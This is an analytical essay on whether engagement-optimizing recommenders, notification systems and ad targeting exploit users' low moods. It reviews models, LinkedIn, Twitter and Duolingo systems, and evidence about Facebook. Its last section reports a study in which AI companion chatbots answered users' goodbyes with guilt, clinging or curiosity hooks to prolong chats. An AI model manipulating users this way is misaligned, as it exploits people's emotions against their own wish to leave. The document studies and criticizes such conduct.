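Rewarding the system for days retained rather than minutes would favour restorative content whenever c is above zero. But c could be negative. If low mood makes her scroll out of habit and put off deleting the app, the same reward favours absorbing content. Anyone who argues that retention protects users therefore needs to estimate how low mood affects quitting in their own product. Adding a wellbeing term to the reward would make the ranking of policies depend less on that estimate.

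Real users also come back after leaving. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that chooses between content that earns revenue and content that satisfies the user. A more satisfied user is more likely to keep using the app. Once she has left, "friction" makes her less likely to return. More friction always reduces the platform's revenue, but it can increase use because the platform then has to do more to keep her satisfied.

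As a made-up example, suppose a satisfied user has a 90% chance of using the app at the next step, a dissatisfied user has a 50% chance, and γ is 0.99. Without friction, the formula from Calvano and colleagues gives the next visit a weight of 0.999 if she is satisfied and 0.990 if she is not, so the platform loses almost nothing when she is dissatisfied. With enough friction that leaving cuts her chance of returning by 95%, the weights become 0.98 and 0.86. Calvano and colleagues mention push notifications as one thing that lowers friction. A company that is good at getting users to return may therefore have less reason to avoid driving them away.

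Industry research shows how a recommender can be optimized for retention without considering users' wellbeing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that optimizing only immediate engagement could hurt long-term user value. Its method trains a recommender on what users do soon after a recommendation, because retention takes too long to observe and is hard to attribute to particular recommendations. Online tests found significant gains in engagement and retention, but both can rise while users feel worse.

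*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of addictive short-video use, meant mainly to help reduce it. Its conclusion says the simulator could also help platforms schedule content so that adults keep coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout". A system designed that way would protect users from burnout but not from milder harms.

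### Harm that needs no planning

Most published models track value, tastes or beliefs instead of mood. They can show that a company gains from something users would not choose for themselves, but applying them to low mood takes an extra step.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a platform that wants to make its users happy. Each user has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", and only system 2's preferences count towards her welfare. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, system 1 can still carry her on to the next item, with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks that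 are hard to stop eating. Her expected welfare and session length are

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

For example, let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness, she views 5 items and gains 5. At p = 0.5 she views 6 and gains 4, and at p = 0.8 she views 9 and gains 1. At p = 5/6 she views 10 and gains nothing, and if p rises further she stops visiting.

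The platform observes session length but not welfare. Sessions also get longer when q rises, which is good for the user, so the platform can't tell from their length whether it is helping. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. The same holds when more moreish content is also more valuable, though welfare can then rise with engagement for a while before falling to zero as engagement keeps climbing.

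This argument doesn't require the platform to look ahead, since a company that tries different content and keeps whatever lengthens sessions will reach the same result. It does require the user to look ahead very well, because she has to know the average value of a visit and stay away once that value is negative. A user who underestimated p would keep visiting even when the average visit left her worse off. The model also draws every item from the same distribution and carries nothing over between sessions, so it can't represent a mood that lasts until the next day.

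*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly divides the appeal of items into enrichment and temptation, and proposes steering users towards enrichment. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) instead studies what users could do for themselves. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a distracting song keeps a user listening for 30 minutes, while the calm music she would rather have while working keeps her listening for 10. If she always accepts the calm music, she has to refuse the distracting song more than two times in three before recommending it yields less listening time on average. Each refusal leaves her worse off now but benefits her later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the algorithm steers the rest towards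 its own objective. Users can look much less far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a platform that chooses how addictive its service is. More addictiveness makes the service less worth joining but makes each extra minute more attractive to someone who has joined. The paper illustrates this with a benefit of 1 − e^−(a−d) and a cost of 0.5a, where a is attention and d is addictiveness. Suppose the user has plenty of time and there is only one platform. With d at zero, she gives it 0.69 units of attention and gets a net benefit of 0.15. The platform does best by raising d to 0.31, at which point she gives it a full unit of attention and her net benefit falls to zero.

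This result matches the one Kleinberg and colleagues found for a platform that, unlike this one, is meant to benefit its users. In both models, the user's freedom to leave ensures only that she is no worse off than if she had never joined.

Competition does not reliably make platforms less addictive. Ichihashi and Kim find that when the user's time is scarce, two platforms choose more addictiveness than a single platform would, because each can take time from the other. When the user has plenty of time, they choose the same amount or less. In their model, platforms that earn only from a fixed price set addictiveness to zero. The model is essentially static and assumes the user understands what she is joining, so it describes a company's incentives when designing a product, not what a ranker learns from one user's history.

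The simulation in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-mood example. The simulated user moves between healthy states, short use, prolonged use and unpleasant aftereffects. Short use can turn into prolonged use with a set probability, such as 50%. She chooses partly by planning and partly from habit. The recommender gets +1 when she accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it, and it keeps a running average of these rewards for each kind of content. It has no model of her state and does not plan.

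Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender was built only for engagement, users for whom most content was addictive usually ended up in addictive patterns, while the users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. The harm came from how users learned, and the recommender only had to supply content they accepted. Adding a second module, which was rewarded when users stayed away and penalized for prolonged use, reduced addictive patterns, but many users eventually left altogether. Updating both modules after every interaction kept more users in balanced use.

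Livella and colleagues call simulated users "addicted" when they choose short-term rewards too often, and say that the term is not a clinical diagnosis. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), which uses a similar model, applies the term to any user who does not follow the optimal policy. Neither simulation can show how many real people are affected.

### Harm that planning causes or makes worse

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. She learns whether a product is good by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that she gets no bad news about them until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ. The platform knows from data on similar users which products start out glossy, and she doesn't realize that it knows.

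If gloss wears off quickly, the platform steers the user away from glossy products because she would soon notice their flaws, and both sides gain from the data. If gloss lasts, the platform steers her towards them. Her confidence grows as long as she gets no bad news, so the platform can charge more, and she ends up worse off than if it had no data. Offering more products can then make her even worse off, since the platform is more likely to have a glossy one.

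Both the help and the harm in this model depend on the platform planning ahead. At any moment, the platform can charge exactly what the user believes the product is worth. A platform maximizing only today's revenue would therefore always offer the product she currently rates highest, whether or not it was glossy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a platform without the extra data behaves this way.

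The result suggests asking how soon a feed's users notice harm. Someone who stays up scrolling feels tired the next morning, but may never connect a month of low mood with what she watched. The harm also depends on her not knowing what the platform has learned from its data. If she knew, she could treat any offer other than her current favourite as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform would then be unable to use its advantage.

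In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a short-horizon and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users with tastes in some regions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those regions.

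| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction but much less, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by almost a third, leaving it only 8% below the short-horizon recommender's.

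Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting is like this. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The experiment shows that standard training will find a way to gain from changing users when one exists. Whether low mood offers such a way depends on numbers like those in the two-mood table, measured on real users.

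### When a short-horizon system acts as if it planned

The two kinds of system are not sharply distinct. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's results, and revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training. In the two-mood example, the incentive to lower her mood on good days is present whichever system runs the feed, but it is not revealed in a short-horizon ranker that can observe her mood.

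Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether such incentives stay hidden. At each step, a program chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point, so it resembles giving up 5 minutes on a good day. A program trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and programs given ordinary training almost always did.

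The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from immediate rewards. But in large populations the programs often ended up cooperating, because those that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied. Choosing between short-horizon rankers by how well they retain users is a similar form of selection.

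Selection wasn't necessary either. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with γ set to zero and no population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A program that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward is high, and it wrongly credits that reward to its current cooperation. The mood-blind ranker makes the same mistake when absorbing content has made a user low and it credits that content with the user's long sessions.

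In a toy news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows only that the training method can increase the change. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this increase by rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the small tests but failed in the news recommender. An auditor who learns that a ranker has γ set to zero still has to ask where its training data came from and how the company decides which version to keep.

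## Finding out what a system senses and when it acts

Even if an optimizer could gain from a user's low mood, a deployed system may not be able to act on it. To find out whether it can, an examiner should list the signals that might reveal the user's state, the controls that determine when something reaches her, and the metric that rewards the system for using them.

### Drawing up the inventory

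The signals are mostly ordinary records of use. Each has innocent explanations as well.

| Signal | What it might reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour and day | Sleeplessness, dread of the working week | Shift work, travel |
| Session history | Longer or more frequent use when low | A train journey, breaking news |
| Posts, messages and searches | Feelings the user describes or asks about | Song lyrics, worry about a friend |
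| Deletions | Embarrassment or regret | A typo, a better photo |
| Scrolling pace | Restlessness or tiredness | A slow connection, dull posts |
| Responses to alerts | Being easy to draw back | Having the phone in hand anyway |
| Data from outside the app | Money or health worries | A gift, a shared device |

For each signal, the examiner should ask whether the company records it, whether the model receives it, and how soon. If a low mood lasts an hour and the model receives new data overnight, the system can learn that a user's mood tends to be low on Sundays but can't respond to a low mood before it ends.

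Since ordinary signals can stand in for a mood label, the examiner should also test how much they reveal together. The examiner could ask volunteers to rate their mood during the day and try to predict the ratings from the model's own inputs, much as Ahmed and colleagues did with regret. If the inputs predict mood no better than the hour alone, the system probably isn't adapting to those volunteers' moods beyond what the hour predicts. If they predict it well, the system has the information, but a separate test is needed to show whether the system uses it.

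Notifications give a system the most direct control over timing because they reach people who aren't using the app. Feed order also affects timing, since the ranker determines whether a user sees a post in the first minute or after half an hour of scrolling. Advertisers can limit a campaign to certain hours, and an auction determines which of the available ads is shown at each moment. Different teams may run these systems, so the examiner needs a separate entry for each one.

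The metric's entry should include its time window. A system that counts only visits in the next two hours learns different behaviour from one that also counts visits next week. The entry should also name any metric managers use to choose between finished versions. For the woman in the opening example, the entry for alerts would list the hour and her session history as signals, the time of the daily alert as the lever, and her use of the app as the metric.

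### How LinkedIn decides when to send an alert

LinkedIn has published an unusually full account of such a system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system handles alerts that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. It puts these in a queue for each user and decides every few hours whether to send the one at the top.

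LinkedIn's earlier system predicted the chance of a visit with and without the alert, and sent the alert if

[P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)] ÷ P(visit if not sent) > τ

where τ is a threshold that staff set by testing different values on live users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert raises a user's chance of visiting from 20% to 24% on an ordinary day. The left side is then 0.2. On a day when she keeps checking her phone, the alert raises the chance from 40% to 55%, and the left side is 0.375. With τ at 0.3, the system sends the alert only on the second day.

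The new system replaces the threshold with reinforcement learning. Its parts are:

- **State:** the number of unseen notifications on the app's badge, the number waiting in the queue, recent alerts, the user's last visit, her visits over the past week, and profile details such as locale and network size.
- **Action:** send the alert or put it back in the queue.
- **Reward:** a visit to LinkedIn before the next decision.
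- **Horizon:** the total of all later visits, discounted by γ.

A neural network estimates the value of each action, and the system picks the higher one:

value of action = expected visits before the next decision + γ × value of the best action at the next decision

For example, suppose γ is 0.9. Sending an alert now gives a 30% chance of a visit and leaves the user in a state worth 2 future visits, so it is worth 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. Holding the alert gives a 25% chance of a visit but leaves her in a state worth 2.1, because the alert is still available and she is less tired of being interrupted. Holding is worth 0.25 + 1.89 = 2.14, so the system holds the alert.

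The weight such a system gives to later outcomes depends on the time between decisions as well as on γ. LinkedIn's simulator uses four-hour steps. With γ at 0.9, a visit a day later would count for 53% as much as an immediate one, and a visit a week later for 1%. With γ at 0.99, a visit a week later would count for 66%. Yuan and colleagues do not give the value of γ they used, so an examiner would have to ask for it.

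Yuan and colleagues trained the network on logs because learning by trial and error on live users could have annoyed many of them. For one week, the system followed the old rule for a small percentage of users but occasionally made a random choice instead. Without the random choices, the logs would contain no examples of what happens when the system holds an alert that the old rule would have sent.

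Training a network on logs often fails. When Yuan and colleagues trained 128 networks on the same simulated data with different settings, only 38 earned more visits than the policy that had produced the data. They therefore estimated how well each network trained on the real logs would do before testing the most promising ones on live users. The estimates gave more weight to logged situations and decisions that would have been more common if the network had been in use.

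In a week-long experiment, the new system raised the number of sessions by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. The click rate rose by 4.53%, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Yuan and colleagues attribute the last two changes mainly to the lower volume. LinkedIn then deployed the system fully.

Fewer interruptions and fewer complaints are probably good for users, but the averages combine all users and all hours. The same figures could have come from a system that sent far fewer alerts to most people and more to those who were awake and miserable at 1 a.m.

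The state and the reward don't include mood, but recent activity could reflect it. If the user in the example checks her phone more when she is low, her last visit will be more recent and her weekly count higher. The network can learn that alerts work well on people with this pattern. If she withdraws when she is low instead, the network could learn to leave her alone or to send more alerts to bring her back, depending on which leads to more visits.

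Two features of the design limit how closely the system could follow her mood. The network learns from many users' logs, so a pattern has to hold across users with similar inputs, not just for her. The system also reviews her queue only every few hours, so it could miss a mood that passes between reviews. It might pick up her mood indirectly through the time of day. Yuan and colleagues mention the time of the week only as an input to their simulator, but they give only examples of the production system's inputs.

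### Longer horizons and fewer alerts

LinkedIn's second system, described in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), also handles urgent alerts. Its reward counts visits and clicks and subtracts a penalty for each alert sent. The researchers tested two versions, one with an extra safeguard against overrating actions that were rare in the logs.

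| Change compared with the previous system | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Sessions | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Both versions had the same kinds of objective, but one sent more alerts and lost weekly users, while the other sent fewer alerts and gained weekly users. An examiner who reads only the reward formula could therefore misjudge what the system does. LinkedIn extended the version with the safeguard to all users, and Prabhakar and colleagues say the system serves hundreds of millions of people.

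Twitter's engineers found a similar benefit from looking further ahead. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that a system rewarded only for immediate opens will always send an alert, because only a sent alert can be opened. Their alternative counts opens over several days. It models how a user's chance of opening the next alert changes with her streak, the number of alerts in a row that she has opened (positive) or ignored (negative). If she opens three and ignores the fourth, the streak goes from 3 to −1.

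Suppose someone opens 10% of notifications on average, and opening three in a row multiplies her chance of opening the next by 1.5, so the system predicts 15%. The multiplier comes from the logs of users with similar notification habits. The streak doesn't show why she opened them. She may have found them useful, or she may have been lonely that evening. In a live experiment, the new system sent fewer notifications than the old one and had a higher open rate, while engagement stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that opening a notification doesn't guarantee that the user gets value from it.

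### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo, a language-learning app, uses a different method to choose the wording of its daily practice reminders. Its researchers call the method a "sleeping, recovering" bandit. Like the satiation model in *Rebounding Bandits*, it accounts for how an option, in this case a message template, becomes less effective with use and recovers with rest.

A template is "sleeping" when it doesn't suit the user's situation. Boykis, in *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, gives the example of a message about a "streak wager", a game feature that applies to only a fraction of users on any day. "Recovering" refers to the rest. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) studies the general problem, in which an option's expected reward depends on how long ago the program last chose it. A simple version is

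chance of practice = F − L × 0.5^(d/h)

where F is the chance when the message is fresh, L is the drop right after use, d is the number of days since then, and h is the number of days it takes to recover half the drop. With made-up values of F = 10%, L = 4 points and h = 5 days, the chance is 6.5% the next day, 8% after five days and 9% after ten. A weaker message with a fresh chance of 8% is therefore the better choice for the next day.

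Sources disagree about whether this system controls timing. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) presents it as a way to optimize when to send messages. O'Brien and colleagues say it chooses which notification to send and doesn't consider when. Duolingo's own account, *Hi, it’s Duo*, supports them by describing the task as finding the right reminder for each learner each day. The bandit thus affects how soon a message is repeated, but not what time of day a reminder arrives.

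Duolingo released data on 200 million reminders sent over 35 days, including whether each user "converted" within two hours. Boykis reports that the new method raised daily active users by 0.5%. In another newsletter, she explains that Duolingo also tracked retention and lessons completed.

None of these measures includes mood, but the wording of a message could affect it. In its account, Duolingo jokes that most people have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty". If messages that cause guilt get more people to practise, a bandit that counts only practice will favour those messages. The joke is not evidence that guilt gets people to practise, and many learners may welcome the push.

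The eligibility rules raise a more direct concern. According to *Summary of system*, an online summary by andymakes, some templates are available only when the learner is about to lose a streak of daily practice. This could be a vulnerable moment, a time when a person is easier to influence than usual or more easily harmed by what they see. The system can identify this moment without inferring the learner's feelings, because the app created the streak and tracks when it will end.

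### What marketers and Facebook wrote about vulnerable moments

The engineering papers show how systems use signals without mentioning mood. Documents from marketing and advertising mention mood often but contain much less about systems. They can provide evidence at four levels:

- **Sales pitch:** someone proposes using people's feelings to sell to them.
- **Capability:** a company can identify those feelings or act on them.
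- **Deployed practice:** a company has done so with real users.
- **Measured effect:** someone has compared what happens with and without the practice.

*New Beauty Study Reveals Days, Times And Occasions When U.S. Women Feel…* (2013), from the media planning agency PHD, reports a survey of 648 American women meant to help beauty companies time their messages. Monday was the worst day, named by 46%, while 39% named Sunday. Respondents said they felt they looked their worst between 5 and 9 a.m. (69%) and after 10 p.m. (54%). Some also named times when they were stressed, crying, depressed or lonely.

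PHD advised advertisers to "concentrate media during prime vulnerability moments", with content such as "instant beauty rescues". It also recommended a different campaign for Thursdays, when women felt best. An advertiser could target the vulnerable moments just by booking ads for Monday mornings, without data about any individual.

The release names no advertiser that followed the advice and doesn't test whether women are easier to persuade at these times. It relies on women's memories of how they felt, not on ratings made at the time. The result also differs from the usual daily mood cycle. In the survey by Bu and colleagues, people felt best early in the day. A woman may feel unattractive at a time when she doesn't feel low in general, so an examiner has to specify which vulnerability is at issue.

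Facebook's document is more serious because the company had data on individuals. On 1 May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on 23 leaked pages from Facebook's Sydney office, marked "Confidential: Internal Only". *What's on your mind?* (2017), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, lists the groups as 1.9 million high-school users with an average age of 16, 1.5 million tertiary students averaging 21, and 3 million young workers averaging 26. About 70% of these people were in the two older groups.

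Dixit, in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, puts the youngest at 14. According to this account, Facebook could tell from what young people posted and whom they interacted with when they felt:

- "worthless", "insecure", "defeated" or "anxious"
- "nervous", "silly", "stupid" or "useless"
- "stressed" or a "failure".

It then described how advertisers could reach them when they "need a confidence boost". The document also described a weekly pattern, with Monday to Thursday for "building confidence" and the weekend for "broadcasting achievements". A letter from advocates published by the Center for Digital Democracy, again relying on *The Australian*, says that Facebook could analyse in real time how young users expressed emotion.

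Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It acknowledged that the research had gone to an advertiser and had not followed the company's review process. Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reports that Australia's online-safety office gave a similar account of the data after speaking with Facebook, though the office's statement does not mention any inspection of its own.

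Both the newspaper's account and Facebook's could be accurate. A company can estimate the mood of individual users and give an advertiser only the totals for each day of the week. The advertiser could use those totals to schedule a campaign, but not to identify an unhappy teenager.

Facebook's reply also leaves open whether its ad auction favours moments when users are vulnerable, which can happen without any advertiser asking for it. To rule this out, Facebook would have to test whether its ad delivery changes with users' moods, and Facebook mentions no such test in its reply.

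### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and was its director of global public policy, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it shared this information with advertisers. She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was "a really good time to try and sell her a beauty product". Asked whether the practice had stopped, she said that, to her knowledge, it had not.

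Her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), give a longer list of signals that includes posts people wrote or deleted, photos, comments, private conversations and activity elsewhere on the internet. She says that Meta, as the company is now called, added financial, health and browsing data from data brokers, then sold access so that advertisers could reach people "at the optimal moment". She says this was widespread throughout her time there.

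She worked closely with senior executives and could have heard them discuss these practices. She also recalled a business leader saying that the company should be trumpeting its hold on this age group "from the rooftops". But her testimony is not a technical account, and she gives no date, campaign or number of girls affected for the selfie example.

Her written answers cite two documents, both weaker evidence than her own account. One is a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, rather than momentary states, and companies patent many things they never build. The other is 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions", which is another sales pitch.

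The selfie example combines several claims that need separate evidence. Facebook would have to record the deletion, which any photo service could easily do. The ad system would have to receive that record in time, and the girl would have to see more beauty ads because of it. An examiner with the logs could check this by comparing the ads the girl saw in the hour after a deletion with those she saw at the same hour on other days. The testimony is the only public evidence for the later steps.

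Meta rejected the testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred to its 2017 statement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*.

### Documents made public in 2025 and 2026

Internal messages released a week after the hearing make that statement look less reassuring. In a letter to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted Facebook staff discussing how to respond to *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company couldn't confirm that it did not target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

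This could mean that Sherman knew of such targeting, or that the ad system used so many behavioural signals that nobody could rule it out. The published statement was narrower than Kaplan's question and denied only that Facebook offered *tools* for emotional targeting. In another exchange, an employee said that a list of research topics included young mothers and their emotional state. That shows an interest in the subject, but not what the company did with the research.

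The senators next disclosed a draft presentation about a 2014 Facebook study that surveyed 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 about how they responded to social media, including which emotional triggers led them to spread branded content. In a letter reproduced in *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), the senators say the presentation's intended audience included agencies, brands and sales staff. The presentation shows that Facebook was preparing material on young people's emotions for commercial use three years before the leak. The senators argue that it appears to contradict Facebook's 2017 statement, but on their description it doesn't, because a survey for marketers is not a targeting tool.

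According to the same letter, Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the staff messages. Meta had supplied already public research on Instagram and teenage girls, and had pointed to a policy on requests for new targeting segments, which it updated after the 2017 article. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote in March that Meta's answers were still incomplete. Grassley renewed the request in July, according to MLex's *US senator queries Meta on whistleblower firings over youth online privacy* (2026).

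Other records concern whether Meta aimed to increase the time people spend on its platforms. The March letter quotes a November 2025 court brief in which the plaintiffs allege that Meta falsely told Congress it had no such aim. *Blackburn Lays Bare Zuckerberg's 'Litany of Lies' to the American People*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent as a company goal. If the feed was also trained to increase time spent, training would have favored the use of any signal that predicted long sessions, but the email alone doesn't establish that the feed was trained this way.

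None of the passages the senators quote describes when Meta sent notifications, or whether a user's state affected their timing. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026) describes a jury verdict against Meta and Google, but the verdict does not by itself settle these questions. Some of the missing evidence may never have existed. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that more recently unredacted documents suggest Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. If so, the absence of a damaging study from Meta's files would be weak evidence that no harm occurred.

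### Grading the evidence and asking for what is missing

| Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's two systems | Deployed practice, with a measured effect on use | How users felt, and which moments the systems chose |
| Twitter's experiment | Measured effect on use | Why users opened alerts, and how they felt afterwards |
| Duolingo's reminders | Deployed practice, with a measured effect on use | How different messages made learners feel |
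| PHD's survey | Sales pitch | An advertiser that followed it, and any effect on sales or mood |
| Facebook's 2017 document | Sales pitch and a reported capability | How accurate the inferences were, and any campaign that used them |
| Wynn-Williams's testimony | Alleged deployed practice | Logs, dates and campaigns |
| Kaplan and Sherman's messages | Inability to deny a practice | What staff had checked, and what the ad system did |
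| Facebook's 2014 youth study | Research for a sales pitch | A link to any targeting system |
| Zuckerberg's 2015 email | A company goal for time spent | A link to the training target of any model |

The best-documented systems have measured effects on use but no data on mood, and the documents that discuss mood have no measured effects at all. An examiner who can demand records should try to connect the two by asking for:

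- the inputs, training targets and update times of each notification, feed and ad model, including past versions
- a time-stamped log of what each system showed or sent, together with the alerts it considered and held back
- the probability of each choice, wherever the system chose at random
- any mood ratings the company collected, in a form that independent researchers can match to the logs while protecting users' privacy.

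The alerts that the system held back are easy to overlook. Suppose a user received ten alerts on evenings when her mood was low and five on ordinary evenings. If the system had twenty candidate alerts on the low evenings and ten on the ordinary ones, it sent half of them in both cases, and the difference came from how much news there was to send. If it had twenty on each, it sent half on the low evenings and a quarter on the ordinary ones, so it was twice as likely to send a candidate alert when she was low.

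## Checking how a system treats people who try to stop

People who stop using a product disappear from most of the logs an examiner would ask for, but the company still includes them in its figures. How the company counts them affects whether it leaves them alone.

### How products count departures and returns

Companies commonly sort users by comparing two periods, such as this month and last month. A new user is active for the first time, and a retained user was active in both months. A lapsed user was active last month but not this month. A returned user is active this month after missing at least one. The groups fit together like this:

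active users this month = active users last month + new + returned − lapsed

Suppose an app starts with 1,000,000 active users, loses 100,000 in a month, attracts 60,000 new ones and gets 50,000 former users back. It grows by 10,000, but without the returns it would have shrunk by 40,000. A team that raises returns by a tenth adds 5,000 users, equal to half the month's growth.

By this count, a woman who quits and relapses every other month is a returned user six times a year. But if she relapses after ten days away, a monthly count records her as retained and does not show the relapse, so an examiner needs her session dates.

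Messages cost almost nothing to send, so a team rewarded for bringing users back has reason to contact nearly everyone who has left. A more careful team would contact the people whose chance of returning rises most with a message. In the logs, someone who quit on purpose can look the same as someone who lost interest, but if the person who quit on purpose still has a strong habit, a message may bring them back more easily. A model trained to find the most responsive lapsed users could then pick out people who are trying to stop, even though nobody intended it to. If people who quit on purpose ignore messages, the model would learn not to select them.

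### Five points to examine

| Point | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exit screen | Steps needed to log off, cancel or delete | Leaving takes more steps than joining |
| First days away | Every message, compared with the days before | Messages increase because the user is absent |
| Streak warnings | When they arrive, and whether the user can pause the streak | Warnings continue after she says she is taking a break |
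| Win-back messages and offers | Who gets them, and which score or label triggered them | Offers grow with past losses or heavy use |
| First session after return | Its length, its content and the user's settings | Limits she had set are gone, or alerts are back on |

An examiner can check part of this by using test accounts for a few weeks and then abandoning them. But a test account has no history of heavy use or large losses, so it may not get the messages that a real user in trouble would get. To see those messages, the examiner needs real users' records.

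Exit screens are the easiest part to inspect. *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) found that setting a deposit limit took an average of three more actions than placing a bet. Several sites also required a minimum balance to withdraw money, which could discourage customers with only a few pounds left from closing their accounts.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

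A chatbot's reply to a goodbye can serve the same purpose as an exit screen. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times for each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two people classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something she would miss.

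The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The manipulative replies came after very short conversations, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show why the apps produced them. A company may have tuned its chatbot for longer sessions, or the underlying model may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction.

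The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
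| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper highlights a 14-fold increase in engagement, which is closest to its result for messages. The largest increase in time spent was about sixfold. Enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages in every group. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A metric that counts messages would count those attempts to leave as engagement.

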